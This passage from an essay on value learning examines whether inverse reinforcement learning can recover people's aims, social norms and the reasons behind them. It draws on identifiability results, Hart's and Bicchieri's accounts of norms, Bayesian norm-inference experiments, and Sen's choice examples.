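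People's systematic departures from rationality are a harder problem. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t, which fits human choices better than a constant discount factor γ does. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home, which is worth 0. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

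Someone who doesn't foresee this change of heart buys the membership and never exercises. Someone who foresees it doesn't buy, and someone who sticks to the original plan buys and exercises. All three have the same reward function. An observer who assumes a constant γ and repeatedly sees the first person buy a membership without using it may conclude that this person enjoys owning one.

Even the correct psychological model may not be enough. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where episodes must end, the behavior of such a person fits both their true reward function and another that would lead a consistent discounter to act differently. The exception is when the consistent discounter's γ matches how the person discounts the next step. So an observer who knows exactly how people put things off still can't generally work out what they would do if they stopped putting things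 off. The theorem covers behavior in a single environment, so it leaves open whether observing a second would help.

In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate also found that a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong account of where actions lead, can make the inferred reward very inaccurate. Such errors can undo the benefit of a second environment. Suppose x is 0 in the aunt example, but the observer takes the patient sibling's γ to be 0.91 instead of 0.95. The sibling values the detour at 0.95, so the observer solves 0.91 − 0.01x = 0.95 and gets x = −4. The observer concludes that both children hate visiting their aunt and are delighted to leave.

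The calculation does not reveal the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong behavioral model still yields a well-defined reward, which may not be the agent's own. More encouragingly, Skalse and Abate report that in experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), errors in the inferred reward shrank as the behavioral model became more accurate.

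If an observer has to guess how rational people are, it may be better to guess low. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a method on simulated agents in small grids, whose behavior ranged from random to optimal. Slightly underestimating the agents' rationality did less harm than overestimating it, and slight underestimates gave the best results when there was little data. This may be because an observer who assumes people never make mistakes will treat every mistake as a clue to their aims.

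Another option is to assume less and accept a weaker conclusion. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film. If an observer assumes only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice eventually vanishes, they can learn which genre is best but not how the others compare. When the viewer faces the same choice every time, the observer can do this just by guessing that the latest pick is the best. If the viewer's choices instead settle into Boltzmann rationality with a known β, the observer can also learn how much better one genre is than another.

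*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the model of rationality with a limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy. Each person's behavior rules out any reward under which they would fall short by more than their limit. Observing enough varied people can be nearly as informative as observing a perfect demonstrator, even if none of them comes close to perfect. But someone has to supply the limits, and it's hard to know how far people fall short of their aims without already knowing the aims.

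Behavior can also look irrational because the record is incomplete. Medical data, for example, may omit something the doctor saw, so that a good decision looks like a poor one. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal. This is useful for finding gaps, but it assumes the doctor acted well, and a strange prescription could equally reflect a bias or an unusual aim.

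### Learning people's biases where their goals are known

Another reply is to study people's planners in tasks where their aims are obvious, then apply the findings to other tasks. Rawat and Rust mention research on professional tennis players that inferred what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. The researchers could infer this because it was safe to assume that the servers wanted to win.

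*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same idea to driving. The researchers treated the drivers' goal as known, which was to reach the destination without hitting cones or parked cars. They estimated the limits of drivers' attention and compared their method with IRL, which assumes that drivers notice everything. They allowed IRL to add a reward for driving over ice so that it could account for the data. IRL could then infer that a driver likes ice when the driver had overlooked it while watching the cones.

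These cases are convincing, but applying the biases elsewhere requires assuming that people think about unfamiliar aims much as they think about familiar ones. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a task with a known goal R₀ reveals p(R₀), but the planner p could still treat every other reward differently. The assumption seems fair for attention while driving, but it's less clear that a person's habits in tennis carry over to keeping a promise or obeying an elder. According to Skalse and Abate, a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the behavioral model from data also ran into significant practical difficulties.

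### Stating the assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. People regularly judge one another's aims and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

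This seems the best reply, partly because the others depend on it. "People are nearly rational" and "tennis players want to win" are both normative assumptions in this sense, and stating them lets others object. But Miller's finding is a reason for caution when studying another group's norms. If Americans and Indians explain the same conduct differently, an observer's idea of a sensible person may be specific to the observer's own culture, as Pike thought scientists' categories were.

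### Acting without settling the aim

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward that fits the observed behavior and choosing the action whose worst possible loss under those rewards is smallest. They call this worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for that decision. If it's small, the observer can act without knowing which reward is right.

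The charity could use this method to decide whether to give each child a second shoe. Suppose a shoe costs the equivalent of 0.2 points. Under Account A, the child leaves the new shoe at home, so giving it wastes 0.2. Under Account B, the child gains 1 point by wearing it, so withholding it loses a net 0.8. Giving the shoe has the smaller worst-case loss, so the charity can give it without finding out why the children wear one shoe.

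When choosing a reward function rather than an action, the safest compromise can be a function that doesn't fit the observed behavior at all. That function may guide a machine well, but it isn't a possible explanation of what anyone wants.

The cautious choice also depends on which explanations the charity has already dismissed. Suppose it also considers the double negative of Account B, in which the children hate shoes but put on every shoe they can find. Giving a second shoe could then lose 1.2 points, including the shoe's price, while withholding it could lose only 0.8, so the cautious choice is to send nothing.

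## Can an observer tell a norm from a shared habit or taste?

Suppose every child in a town wears shoes to school. The town may require shoes, or the road may be full of thorns. An observer who knew how much each child disliked thorns could predict that they would wear shoes in either case, but still wouldn't know whether the town had a norm. A norm exists only if people hold one another to it, which a record of what the children wear doesn't show.

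### Habits and rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules from shared habits by people's attitudes. People who share a habit merely behave alike, while people who share a rule also treat the behavior as a standard. They appeal to it to justify what they do and criticize people who deviate, who generally accept the criticism as fair. Hart called this the internal aspect of rules. According to lecture notes on Hart from MIT OpenCourseWare, the essential feature of a rule is that people who see themselves as bound by it think it gives them a reason to obey or to apply sanctions. A habit lacks this feature, so an outsider can describe it completely.

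An observer would see the difference if a child arrived barefoot. If children in the town wear shoes only because of thorns, the other children may wince. If a rule requires shoes, the teacher may scold the child, who may apologize or offer an excuse.

An observer can report a rule without accepting it. *Three Concepts of Rules* (1991) illustrates the internal attitude with an anthropologist who "goes native" and starts holding everyone, including himself, to the local practices. Hart described such attitudes from outside in a book he called an essay in descriptive sociology.

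Criticism alone doesn't prove that a rule exists. Most people stand back from the edge of a busy road and might call someone careless for not doing so, but few would say that the person had broken a rule. Perry (2012), in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, argues that Hart's theory has serious problems as an account of what it is for a society to have a rule. The theory can still be a useful guide to evidence if the observer notes whether people call a deviation foolish or wrong.

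### Two kinds of expectation

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri asks whether each person's conduct depends on what others do. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Nearly everyone does it, but each person would continue if the others stopped. By contrast, an employee who thinks pay should reflect education wouldn't bother to ask for a salary on that basis if all their colleagues based their requests on seniority.

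On Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a kind of situation and prefer to follow it there on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation, when "expect" means that others think they ought to). Some people need only these two beliefs, while others must also think someone might punish or reward them.

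Tooth-brushing depends on neither expectation. A convention such as putting the fork to the left of the plate can persist with only the empirical expectation, because people mainly want to do what others do. Social norms usually need both expectations, because they often require people to give something up.

This definition allows a norm to exist when nobody can be seen following it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and create a debt. They also hunted alone and in secret, because a hunter who met someone would have to share the catch. An observer counting returned favors and shared meat would have found very little of either, although norms of reciprocity explain much of what the Ik did. Prohibitions are also hard to see. If nobody on a street stares at strangers,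 it may be because staring is rude or because nobody is curious.

People can also follow a norm that few of them believe in. Bicchieri imagines a community where most women dislike wearing a veil and don't think anyone ought to wear one. Each woman believes the others wear it out of religious conviction and expect her to do the same. So they all wear it, which gives each of them more evidence for her mistaken belief. An observer who inferred from their behavior that the women held the norm for religious reasons would make the same mistake.

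### Different motives, same choices

Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to separate following a norm from other motives. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows how, in Bicchieri's account, four kinds of player rank the four outcomes, and the choices that follow from those rankings.

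| Motive | Outcomes from best to worst | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow self-interest | Exploit the other, both cooperate, both defect, be exploited | Defect | Defect |
| Benevolence | Both cooperate, both defect, be exploited, exploit the other | Cooperate | Defect |
| Pure altruism | Be exploited, both cooperate, both defect, exploit the other | Cooperate | Cooperate |
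| Following a norm of cooperation | Both cooperate, both defect, exploit the other, be exploited | Cooperate | Defect |

The benevolent player and the norm follower make the same choice in every case. They disagree only about whether it is worse to exploit or to be exploited, and neither can choose between those outcomes, because switching from one to the other requires both players to change their moves. An observer therefore can't tell them apart by watching them play this game, however long they play.

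A different situation might distinguish a benevolent person from a norm follower. In a large anonymous group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone, so Bicchieri expects a benevolent person to contribute less or nothing and a norm follower to contribute as much as before. As with the child and the aunt, the observer needs a second environment and has to know which one to look for.

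### Signs that people are following a norm

Sanctions are the most familiar sign of a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as typically appearing in regular behavior that sanctions and social pressure keep in place. But a robber also punishes people who refuse to hand over their money, and nobody thinks the victims have a duty to pay. A scolding may express only one person's irritation, so it is better evidence of a norm when it comes from several bystanders who have nothing to gain. The absence of scolding is weaker evidence that there is no norm, since people may leave a norm unenforced.

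The response to a sanction can be more informative than the sanction itself. Someone who apologizes seems to accept the standard, though an apology may also come from fear or politeness. The excuses a group accepts can also help an observer tell a social norm, which people follow if others do, from a moral norm, which they regard as binding whatever others do. Bicchieri (2014) points out in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but that few people would accept "all my fellow soldiers did it" as an excuse for murder.

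Another sign of a norm is that people comply even when it burdens them, because people acting on taste would avoid burdens that bring them no benefit. It is also a sign when people who want different things act the same way. Suppose 30% of diners would return their trays if a cafeteria had no norm about it, and 80% would if it had one. If an observer sees five diners return their trays, the odds that there is a norm rise by a factor of about 135.

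That calculation treats the diners' tastes as independent. If they all want to stretch their legs after lunch, five returned trays are little better evidence of a norm than one. This is why tooth-brushing is poor evidence of a norm, even though nearly everyone does it. Uniform behavior helps an observer identify a norm only when there is some other reason to think that people's desires differ.

### How laypeople infer a norm

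Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether ordinary people reason in this way. They proposed that people treat a norm as a shared cause of everyone's behavior in a setting, whereas desires belong to individuals. If so, people can judge the norm by combining their observations of different individuals.

In the experiment, 200 Americans recruited online each saw two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up or say nothing. The first story tests an obligation and the second a prohibition.

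Tan and Ong randomly assigned participants to different sets of questions. Some judged how likely the norm and the characters' desires were before anyone acted. Others judged how likely each action would be if the norm did or didn't exist, or if the character did or didn't want to do it. Tan and Ong used these answers as the probabilities in their models. About 50 other participants per story said what they would conclude after seeing the actions, and Tan and Ong compared these conclusions with what the models calculated using Bayes' rule.

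As a made-up example, suppose a tray norm starts out 50% likely and the cafeteria figures of 80% and 30% apply. When Bailey leaves the tray, the probability falls to about 22%. Suppose also that Casey would object 30% of the time if there were a norm and 3% of the time otherwise. If Casey then objects, the probability rises to about 74%. Participants also thought a norm less likely after seeing someone break it, and more likely again after seeing someone else object.

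Tan and Ong compared three full models with two cut-down versions. The figures are correlations with participants' average conclusions, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Model | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect both desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
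| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

They favor the model in which norms affect both desires and actions. It had the best average across the two stories, and participants' other answers supported it. People thought characters were more likely to want to return a tray if there was a norm, and also more likely to return it whether or not they wanted to.

The evidence for including norms in the model comes mostly from the littering story. For trays, the model with desires alone did exactly as well as the favored one. Tan and Ong suggest that the littering story separated the models better because prohibitions tend to conflict with what people want. This is also why compliance that goes against a person's desires is a useful sign of a norm.

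The high correlations also describe averages over a handful of questions, and individual participants varied a lot. Many participants were already sure that the norms existed, so the experiment tested learning less well than a story set in an unfamiliar society would have. Because Bailey and Casey are fictional, the results can show how people reason about norms but not how often they are right.

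### An algorithm that learns a group's rules

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, turned the idea of a shared cause into an algorithm. They tested it in a simulated world where agents gather apples beside a river, and the apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and an appearance that marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

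The learner starts with a list of 68 candidate norms, which Oldenburg and Tan generated by combining features of the world. The list has 31 prohibitions, such as not entering a square that holds an apple on someone else's land, and 37 obligations, such as cleaning the river if you are a cleaner and it is more than 30% dirty. Some of the candidates are rules that nobody would want, such as not moving while facing east. Each candidate starts with a probability of 5%.

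The learner then assumes the other agents know the norms and mostly comply while pursuing their own rewards. For each candidate norm, it works out how good every action would be for an agent bound by that norm alone. It converts these values into probabilities using Boltzmann rationality, so better actions are more likely. When another agent acts, the learner raises the probability of the norms that made the action more likely and lowers the probability of those that made it less likely. Once a norm's probability reaches 95%, the learner starts obeying it.

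Oldenburg and Tan's settings give a sense of the speed. An apple is worth 1 point, and breaking a prohibition takes 1 away. If we ignore the small penalty for moving and anything that happens later, an agent would leave an apple on someone else's land about 27% of the time without a prohibition, and 50% of the time with one, because taking the apple and leaving it would then be worth the same. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies the observer's odds that there is a prohibition by about 1.9, and each one taken multiplies them by about 0.7. Ten refusals in a row would raise the probability from 5% to over 95%.

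The number of refusals the learner needs depends on how tempting the apples are. It would need 16 if it knew the agents were indifferent to apples, and nearly 200 if it knew they disliked apples enough to lose 3 points by taking one.

But the learner has to know what the agents want. In this example, an agent that likes apples but is bound by the prohibition behaves like one that is indifferent to apples and free to take them, since both agents leave apples half the time. A learner that wrongly assumed the indifferent agents liked apples would eventually infer a norm that didn't exist. To correct the mistake, it would have to see them leave apples just as often on their own land.

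In the main learning experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned habits by trial and error had needed millions. The exception was a rule that farmers must pay cleaners, for which the learner's average confidence reached only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and frequently failed, so the learner often concluded that there was no such rule, whereas people commonly regard an obligation as binding even when it is hard to fulfill.

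The newcomer also learned many norms that didn't exist. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. That share fell to 6% when the experienced agents followed just one norm. The newcomer accepted false norms partly because the candidates overlapped. Evidence for a duty to clean the river at 30% dirt also supports a duty to clean it at 40%, and the algorithm updates each candidate separately, so accepting one doesn't reduce the support for the other.

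Other errors came from mistaking a regularity for a rule. For example, the learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. No agent followed such a rule, but the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty, so the learner never saw anyone break it. Oldenburg and Tan call these cases accidentally fulfilled prohibitions. Their experiments didn't include sanctions, but they suggest that sanctions could be evidence that a norm exists as well as a motive for following it. Sanctions might have helped here, although an observer would see no sanctions for a rule that nobody breaks.

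The group had more apples and fewer barren fields when it followed the five norms than when it had none. When newcomers gradually replaced older agents, a prohibition on taking apples from sparse orchards survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The obligations tended to die out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because agents had fewer chances to see anyone fulfill them.

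### Learning how much two groups help

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried using IRL to learn from real people, much as *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* had proposed. They recruited 300 US adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist on average, so they expected the Latino participants to help more.

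Participants played a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. Each player has 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. The player on the left has onions close to the stove, while the player on the right has to walk much farther. The left-hand player can put an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, which helps the other player but takes time. The other player was a computer program, though participants didn't know this, and it called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

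In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21).

The researchers then extracted 2,958 short sequences of play, each running from picking up an onion to putting it down. Of these, 476 ended in sharing. They trained one reward function on the Latino participants' sequences and another on the White participants', using features such as the player's position and whether the other player had an onion. The value of the other player having an onion was 0.27 in the function trained on Latino participants and 0.08 in the one trained on White participants, relative to a value of 1 for having onions in one's own pot.

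Oliveira and colleagues first tested whether the difference carried over to six new kitchen layouts. In all six, the Latino-trained function still valued sharing more highly relative to cooking. They then used a different problem, in which an AI agent with a regular income decides at each of 100 steps whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. They replaced "the other player has an onion" by hand with "the other agent has the resource", kept the values of 0.27 and 0.08, and added a penalty for running out of money. Over 100 episodes, the agent with the Latino-trained values donated more often.

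The kitchen results show that IRL can learn an average difference in conduct and reproduce it in modified versions of the task. The donation results are weaker evidence about people, because no participants played the donation game. The researchers assumed that onions and money were the same kind of thing and built the agents on that assumption. Whether Latino and White participants would see it that way is an emic question. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing people on the donation game, and cite a study in which Maasai men played an economic game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

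It's also unclear how much of the difference between the groups is cultural. Men shared more than women, and 48% of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22% of the White participants. The researchers report that the difference remained significant after they accounted for gender. They didn't offer extra pay for soups, so participants who shared gave up only points.

Even if the difference is entirely cultural, the study doesn't show why either group helps. Latino participants may have cared more about the other player, cared less about their scores, thought the layout unfair, or felt that people ought to answer a call for help. The study didn't measure participants' beliefs or intentions, and nobody in the game could criticize a player for keeping the onions. So it doesn't establish that either group was following a norm by Hart's or Bicchieri's standards.

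In the second round, participants played on the harder side, and a program helped half of them. Those it helped shared much more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. The long walk alone therefore wasn't enough to make people more generous. The help may have changed what participants thought players normally did, as Bicchieri's account would predict, but it may also have made them grateful or shown them how useful the bridge was.

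### Where a reason could enter

These methods can recover what a norm requires, at least roughly, if the right norm is among the candidates and the learner knows enough about what people want. None of them represents the reason for the norm. Tan and Ong treat a norm as a statement, such as "people should return their trays", that is either in force or not. Oldenburg and Tan represent a prohibition as some actions and a forbidden result, and an obligation as a trigger, a goal and a deadline. Oliveira and colleagues' reward functions assign values to features of a kitchen.

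A designer could add rationales to the list. "Clean the river so that the apples grow" and "clean the river because it is sacred" could be separate candidates, each with its own probability. But if both require cleaners to act at 30% dirt, the learner couldn't tell them apart without seeing a case where they lead to different behavior, such as a river where no apples grow.

The list would also need an entry for norms that have no rationale. In another of Oldenburg and Tan's experiments, three newcomers with no experienced agent to learn from came to share norms by watching one another and trying out rules they were unsure of. Many of these norms did nothing useful, such as a rule against moving while facing east, which emerged in some runs. Each agent obeyed because the others' behavior had convinced it that the norm existed, and none had a reason for the rule itself.

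## Would a correct reward function tell us the reason?

Suppose an observer has overcome every problem so far and knows people's reward function exactly. That would settle a lot, including whether the child in the aunt example enjoys the visit or only puts up with it for the sake of a shoe. A correct reward function would also separate what people value for its own sake from what they value as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that standard reward learning tends to blend the two, and that even slight blending can cause severe misalignment.

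A correct reward function could also distinguish an honest person from a fearful one. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a simulated shop with a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper. Getting caught stealing it costs the equivalent of $100. A purely selfish shopper steals the trinket if the chance of getting caught is below about 30%. Above that, the selfish shopper buys it, just as an honest one does, but only the honest shopper's reward function includes a penalty for the theft itself.

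The penalty doesn't reveal why the honest shopper objects to theft. One shopper may think it harms the shopkeeper, and another that God forbids it. If both find stealing the trinket equally bad, they can have the same reward function.

### Whose features?

The observer usually chooses the features that a reward function can depend on. In the simulated shop, these features include whether the trinket is on the shelf, whether the shopper is holding it and whether the shopper has bought it. Even if every score is correct, the description remains etic, meaning that it is in the observer's terms.

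Participants may draw distinctions that these features don't capture. If a missing distinction changes what people do, the reward function will make wrong predictions, and the observer may notice. If it changes nothing in the situations the features can describe, the reward function can be perfect without it.

A difference in rationale can easily be of this second kind. For example, if the observer's only features are the amount of dirt in the river and each cleaner's position, the same scores can fit cleaners who want apples and cleaners who think the river is sacred.

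Familiar names for features can hide this problem. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) presents a model that scores chatbot answers using named concepts, such as helpfulness and correctness. The concepts make it easier to see what contributed to a score, but they don't show that the people who preferred one answer were thinking in those terms.

### Learning how people see the situation

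People also differ in the concepts they use to understand what they can do. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2024), Rane, Ho and colleagues imagine someone standing in a bike lane while waiting to cross a road. An observer who assumes the person has noticed the lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

Observers who use IRL normally assume that people plan with the true transition probabilities, T. Rane and colleagues allow for people who plan with a simplified version, T̃, which they call a construal. The observer then infers the reward and the construal together:

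P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃),

where ζ is the recorded sequence of situations and actions. The observer favors pairs that were plausible beforehand and make the recorded actions likely.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much ignoring construals can cost. They compare the policy that standard IRL would learn with the one that an observer who allowed for the construal would learn. In the true environment, the difference in total reward is at most

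γ|R|max/(1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁,

where |R|max is the largest possible reward and the last term measures how far the construal is from the truth. With γ = 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the first factor is 90. If the construal misplaces 5% of the probability of where an action leads, the last term is 0.1, so the loss could be as high as 9. The most anyone could earn in total is 10. An actual mistake may cost far less, since this is only an upper limit.

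To show that such mistakes happen, they describe Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a family bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't realize the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who overlooks her ignorance concludes that she prefers the fast-food place.

Rane and colleagues turned the story into three small mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks with gaps that people could walk through. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred the pink goal but didn't know about the gaps, and reached it in only one of the three mazes. Standard IRL confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink.

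They then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% inferred the right preference, and at least 98% did in each of the other three. People's judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with standard IRL's, though across only four cases. The researchers also asked participants whether the walker knew about the gaps, so participants didn't have to think of that explanation themselves.

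The joint method corrects a mistake about what people want, but the "concepts" it recovers are beliefs about where actions lead. Rane and colleagues wrote the possible construals into the program, and they acknowledge that real settings have countless more features. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would show that Alice prefers the bakery, but not whether she goes for the pastries or out of loyalty to the family.

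People can also understand the goal itself differently. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person wants bold shapes and little text, but the AI produces bright colors and cartoons. Both interpretations are reasonable, and a feature called "appeal to children" would describe a different poster under each.

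### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen devised an example of a choice that depends on how people describe their options. A dinner guest takes nothing when only one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008, *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*).

Let x be taking nothing, y taking the first apple and z taking the second. The guest chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. No fixed ranking fits both choices, because the first requires x to rank above y and the second requires the reverse. Scoring each option separately doesn't help, since the scores would produce a fixed ranking.

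The inconsistency disappears if the observer describes the options differently. The guest would most like to take an apple and leave another, would next prefer to take nothing, and would least like to take the last apple. This ranking fits both choices, but only because the phrase "take the last apple" brings in the norm. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. For example, the same guest might happily eat the last apple if the host handed it over.

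Bossert and Suzumura add a norm to the standard theory of choice by representing it as a list of pairs, each consisting of a set of options and an option that people may not choose from it. Sen's example needs one pair, which rules out taking the apple (y) when the only other option is taking nothing (x). The observer removes the forbidden options and then looks for a ranking of the rest. When one apple is left, taking nothing is the only permitted choice, so it no longer implies that the guest would rather have nothing than an apple.

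The theory is very general because it works for any list that leaves at least one permitted option in each set, wherever the norm came from. But this also means that the list shows which options the norm permits, but not why. The entry is the same whether the guest wants to leave the apple for someone else or is afraid of looking greedy.

A second example of Sen's shows that the list may even describe a norm that doesn't exist. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. As with the apples, adding a third option reverses the choice between the first two. Bossert and Suzumura treat such cases separately, because the offer changes what the person thinks of the acquaintance. But an observer who saw only the choices could explain them equally well by inventing a norm against having tea where there is cocaine. Similarly,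 a guest who leaves the last apple may just suspect that something is wrong with it.

Dietrich and List (2016) try to represent reasons more directly in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. They distinguish options as the modeler describes them from options as the chooser perceives them, much as anthropologists distinguish etic from emic descriptions. In their theory, people see each option as a bundle of properties and care about only some of them. Their character Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and otherwise prefers larger fruit. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, whereas someone who cared only about size would take the banana.

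This theory can explain Sen's guest and predict choices from new baskets. But the modeler still supplies the list of properties that people might care about, and Dietrich and List acknowledge that whether an explanation exists depends on this list. In Pauline's case, "polite" means "not the last available fruit of its kind". If the modeler renamed the property "leaves one for the next guest" or "avoids bad luck", every prediction would stay the same.

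The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar criticism in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and a café serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. A model in which you care only about cup color would correctly predict your choice, even though color isn't one of your reasons.

Schwarz also points out that people often give reasons that aren't things they ultimately value. You may carry an umbrella because it's raining, but what you care about is staying warm and dry. In an IRL model, the reward function would cover staying dry, and the rain would be part of the description of the situation.

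The one-shoe children each wore one shoe because they shared a pair. In Account B, sharing affects which options are available to them, not their reward function. An observer who knew only the reward function would therefore know that the children liked shoes, but not why they wore only one.

### Norms that depend on the past

Arnold and colleagues argue that IRL is a poor way to teach machines ethics. They write that even if a machine saw the right action in every situation, it would know "what to do, but not why to do it". They also argue that people judge an action by what led up to it and what else the person could have done, which ordinary reward functions may leave out.

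Their example of the first problem is abstract, with three situations and two norms, but it works like a child's walk between home and school. At a crossroads on the way, the child should continue to school if coming from home, and continue home if coming from school. If the observer's description gives only the child's location, the right action at the crossroads keeps changing although the situation looks the same.

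Any reward function of the usual kind has a best policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. At the crossroads, a child following such a policy would either never get home or never reach school. A reward function based only on location therefore can't single out the right behavior, because some fixed choice at the crossroads will always score at least as well.

The second problem concerns counterfactuals, meaning what someone could or would have done in other circumstances. When a patient is in pain, one person may call a nurse and another may hold the patient's hand. Both may be following the same norm, and to judge either we'd want to know what else they could have done.

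This objection seems weaker, because an observer with a correct reward function and a good model of the situation can calculate what someone would have done if no nurse had been available. But this doesn't provide the person's own account of the act. In another of Arnold and colleagues' examples, someone standing in line might explain this by giving a purpose (they want a ticket) or a norm (this is how a line works).

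Arnold and colleagues propose storing norms as explicit logical rules, including rules about the order of events. The machine would pursue rewards only through actions that satisfy these rules as far as possible. It could then report which rule it followed, and people could correct the rule if it was wrong.

That would make the machine more accountable, but a rule can also come without a reason. In one of their illustrations, a robot avoids a corner of a grid because a rule forbids going there. They say only that going there is "for some reason immoral". The robot can obey the rule perfectly without a fuller explanation.

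*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* extends the criticism to preferences in general. It points out that ordinary reward functions can't easily express a desire to keep a promise, because whether an act keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier. Using a single score also means assuming that people can always rank their options. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not consider them equally good.

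The paper mainly objects that a preference only orders options and leaves out why people prefer one to another. Adding features such as "helpful" is not enough, because applying such a concept can be complicated. To judge whether an act was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. The paper suggests modeling how people evaluate options by each of their values, how they weigh these evaluations where they can, and how they then decide. But it acknowledges that decisions alone may not provide enough information to learn those values.

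### Can richer rewards answer the objection?

A defender of reward functions can reply that most of these failures come from leaving relevant features out of the description of the situation. If the description includes where the child came from, a reward function can give 1 point for going the right way at the crossroads. If it includes how many apples are left, one reward function fits everything the guest does.

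This reply extends to any pattern of conduct if each situation includes the entire history up to that point. A reward function can then give 1 point for each act that fits the pattern and 0 for any other act, which makes following the pattern the best policy. The pattern could include keeping promises, taking turns or apologizing after a mistake. So rewards can encode what any norm requires, as long as the history records whatever the norm depends on.

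This reply answers the objection about history but not the objection that some options can't be ranked, because a single score ranks every option. The paper notes, however, that researchers can use several separate scores instead.

Such expressive rewards are hard to learn. Arnold and colleagues point out that if every situation includes the whole past, no situation occurs twice, so the observer can't generalize from one to the next. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The shopper may like apples more than oranges, or may want to make exactly that sequence of purchases. A utility function over whole histories can represent either preference, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair can explain anything a person does.

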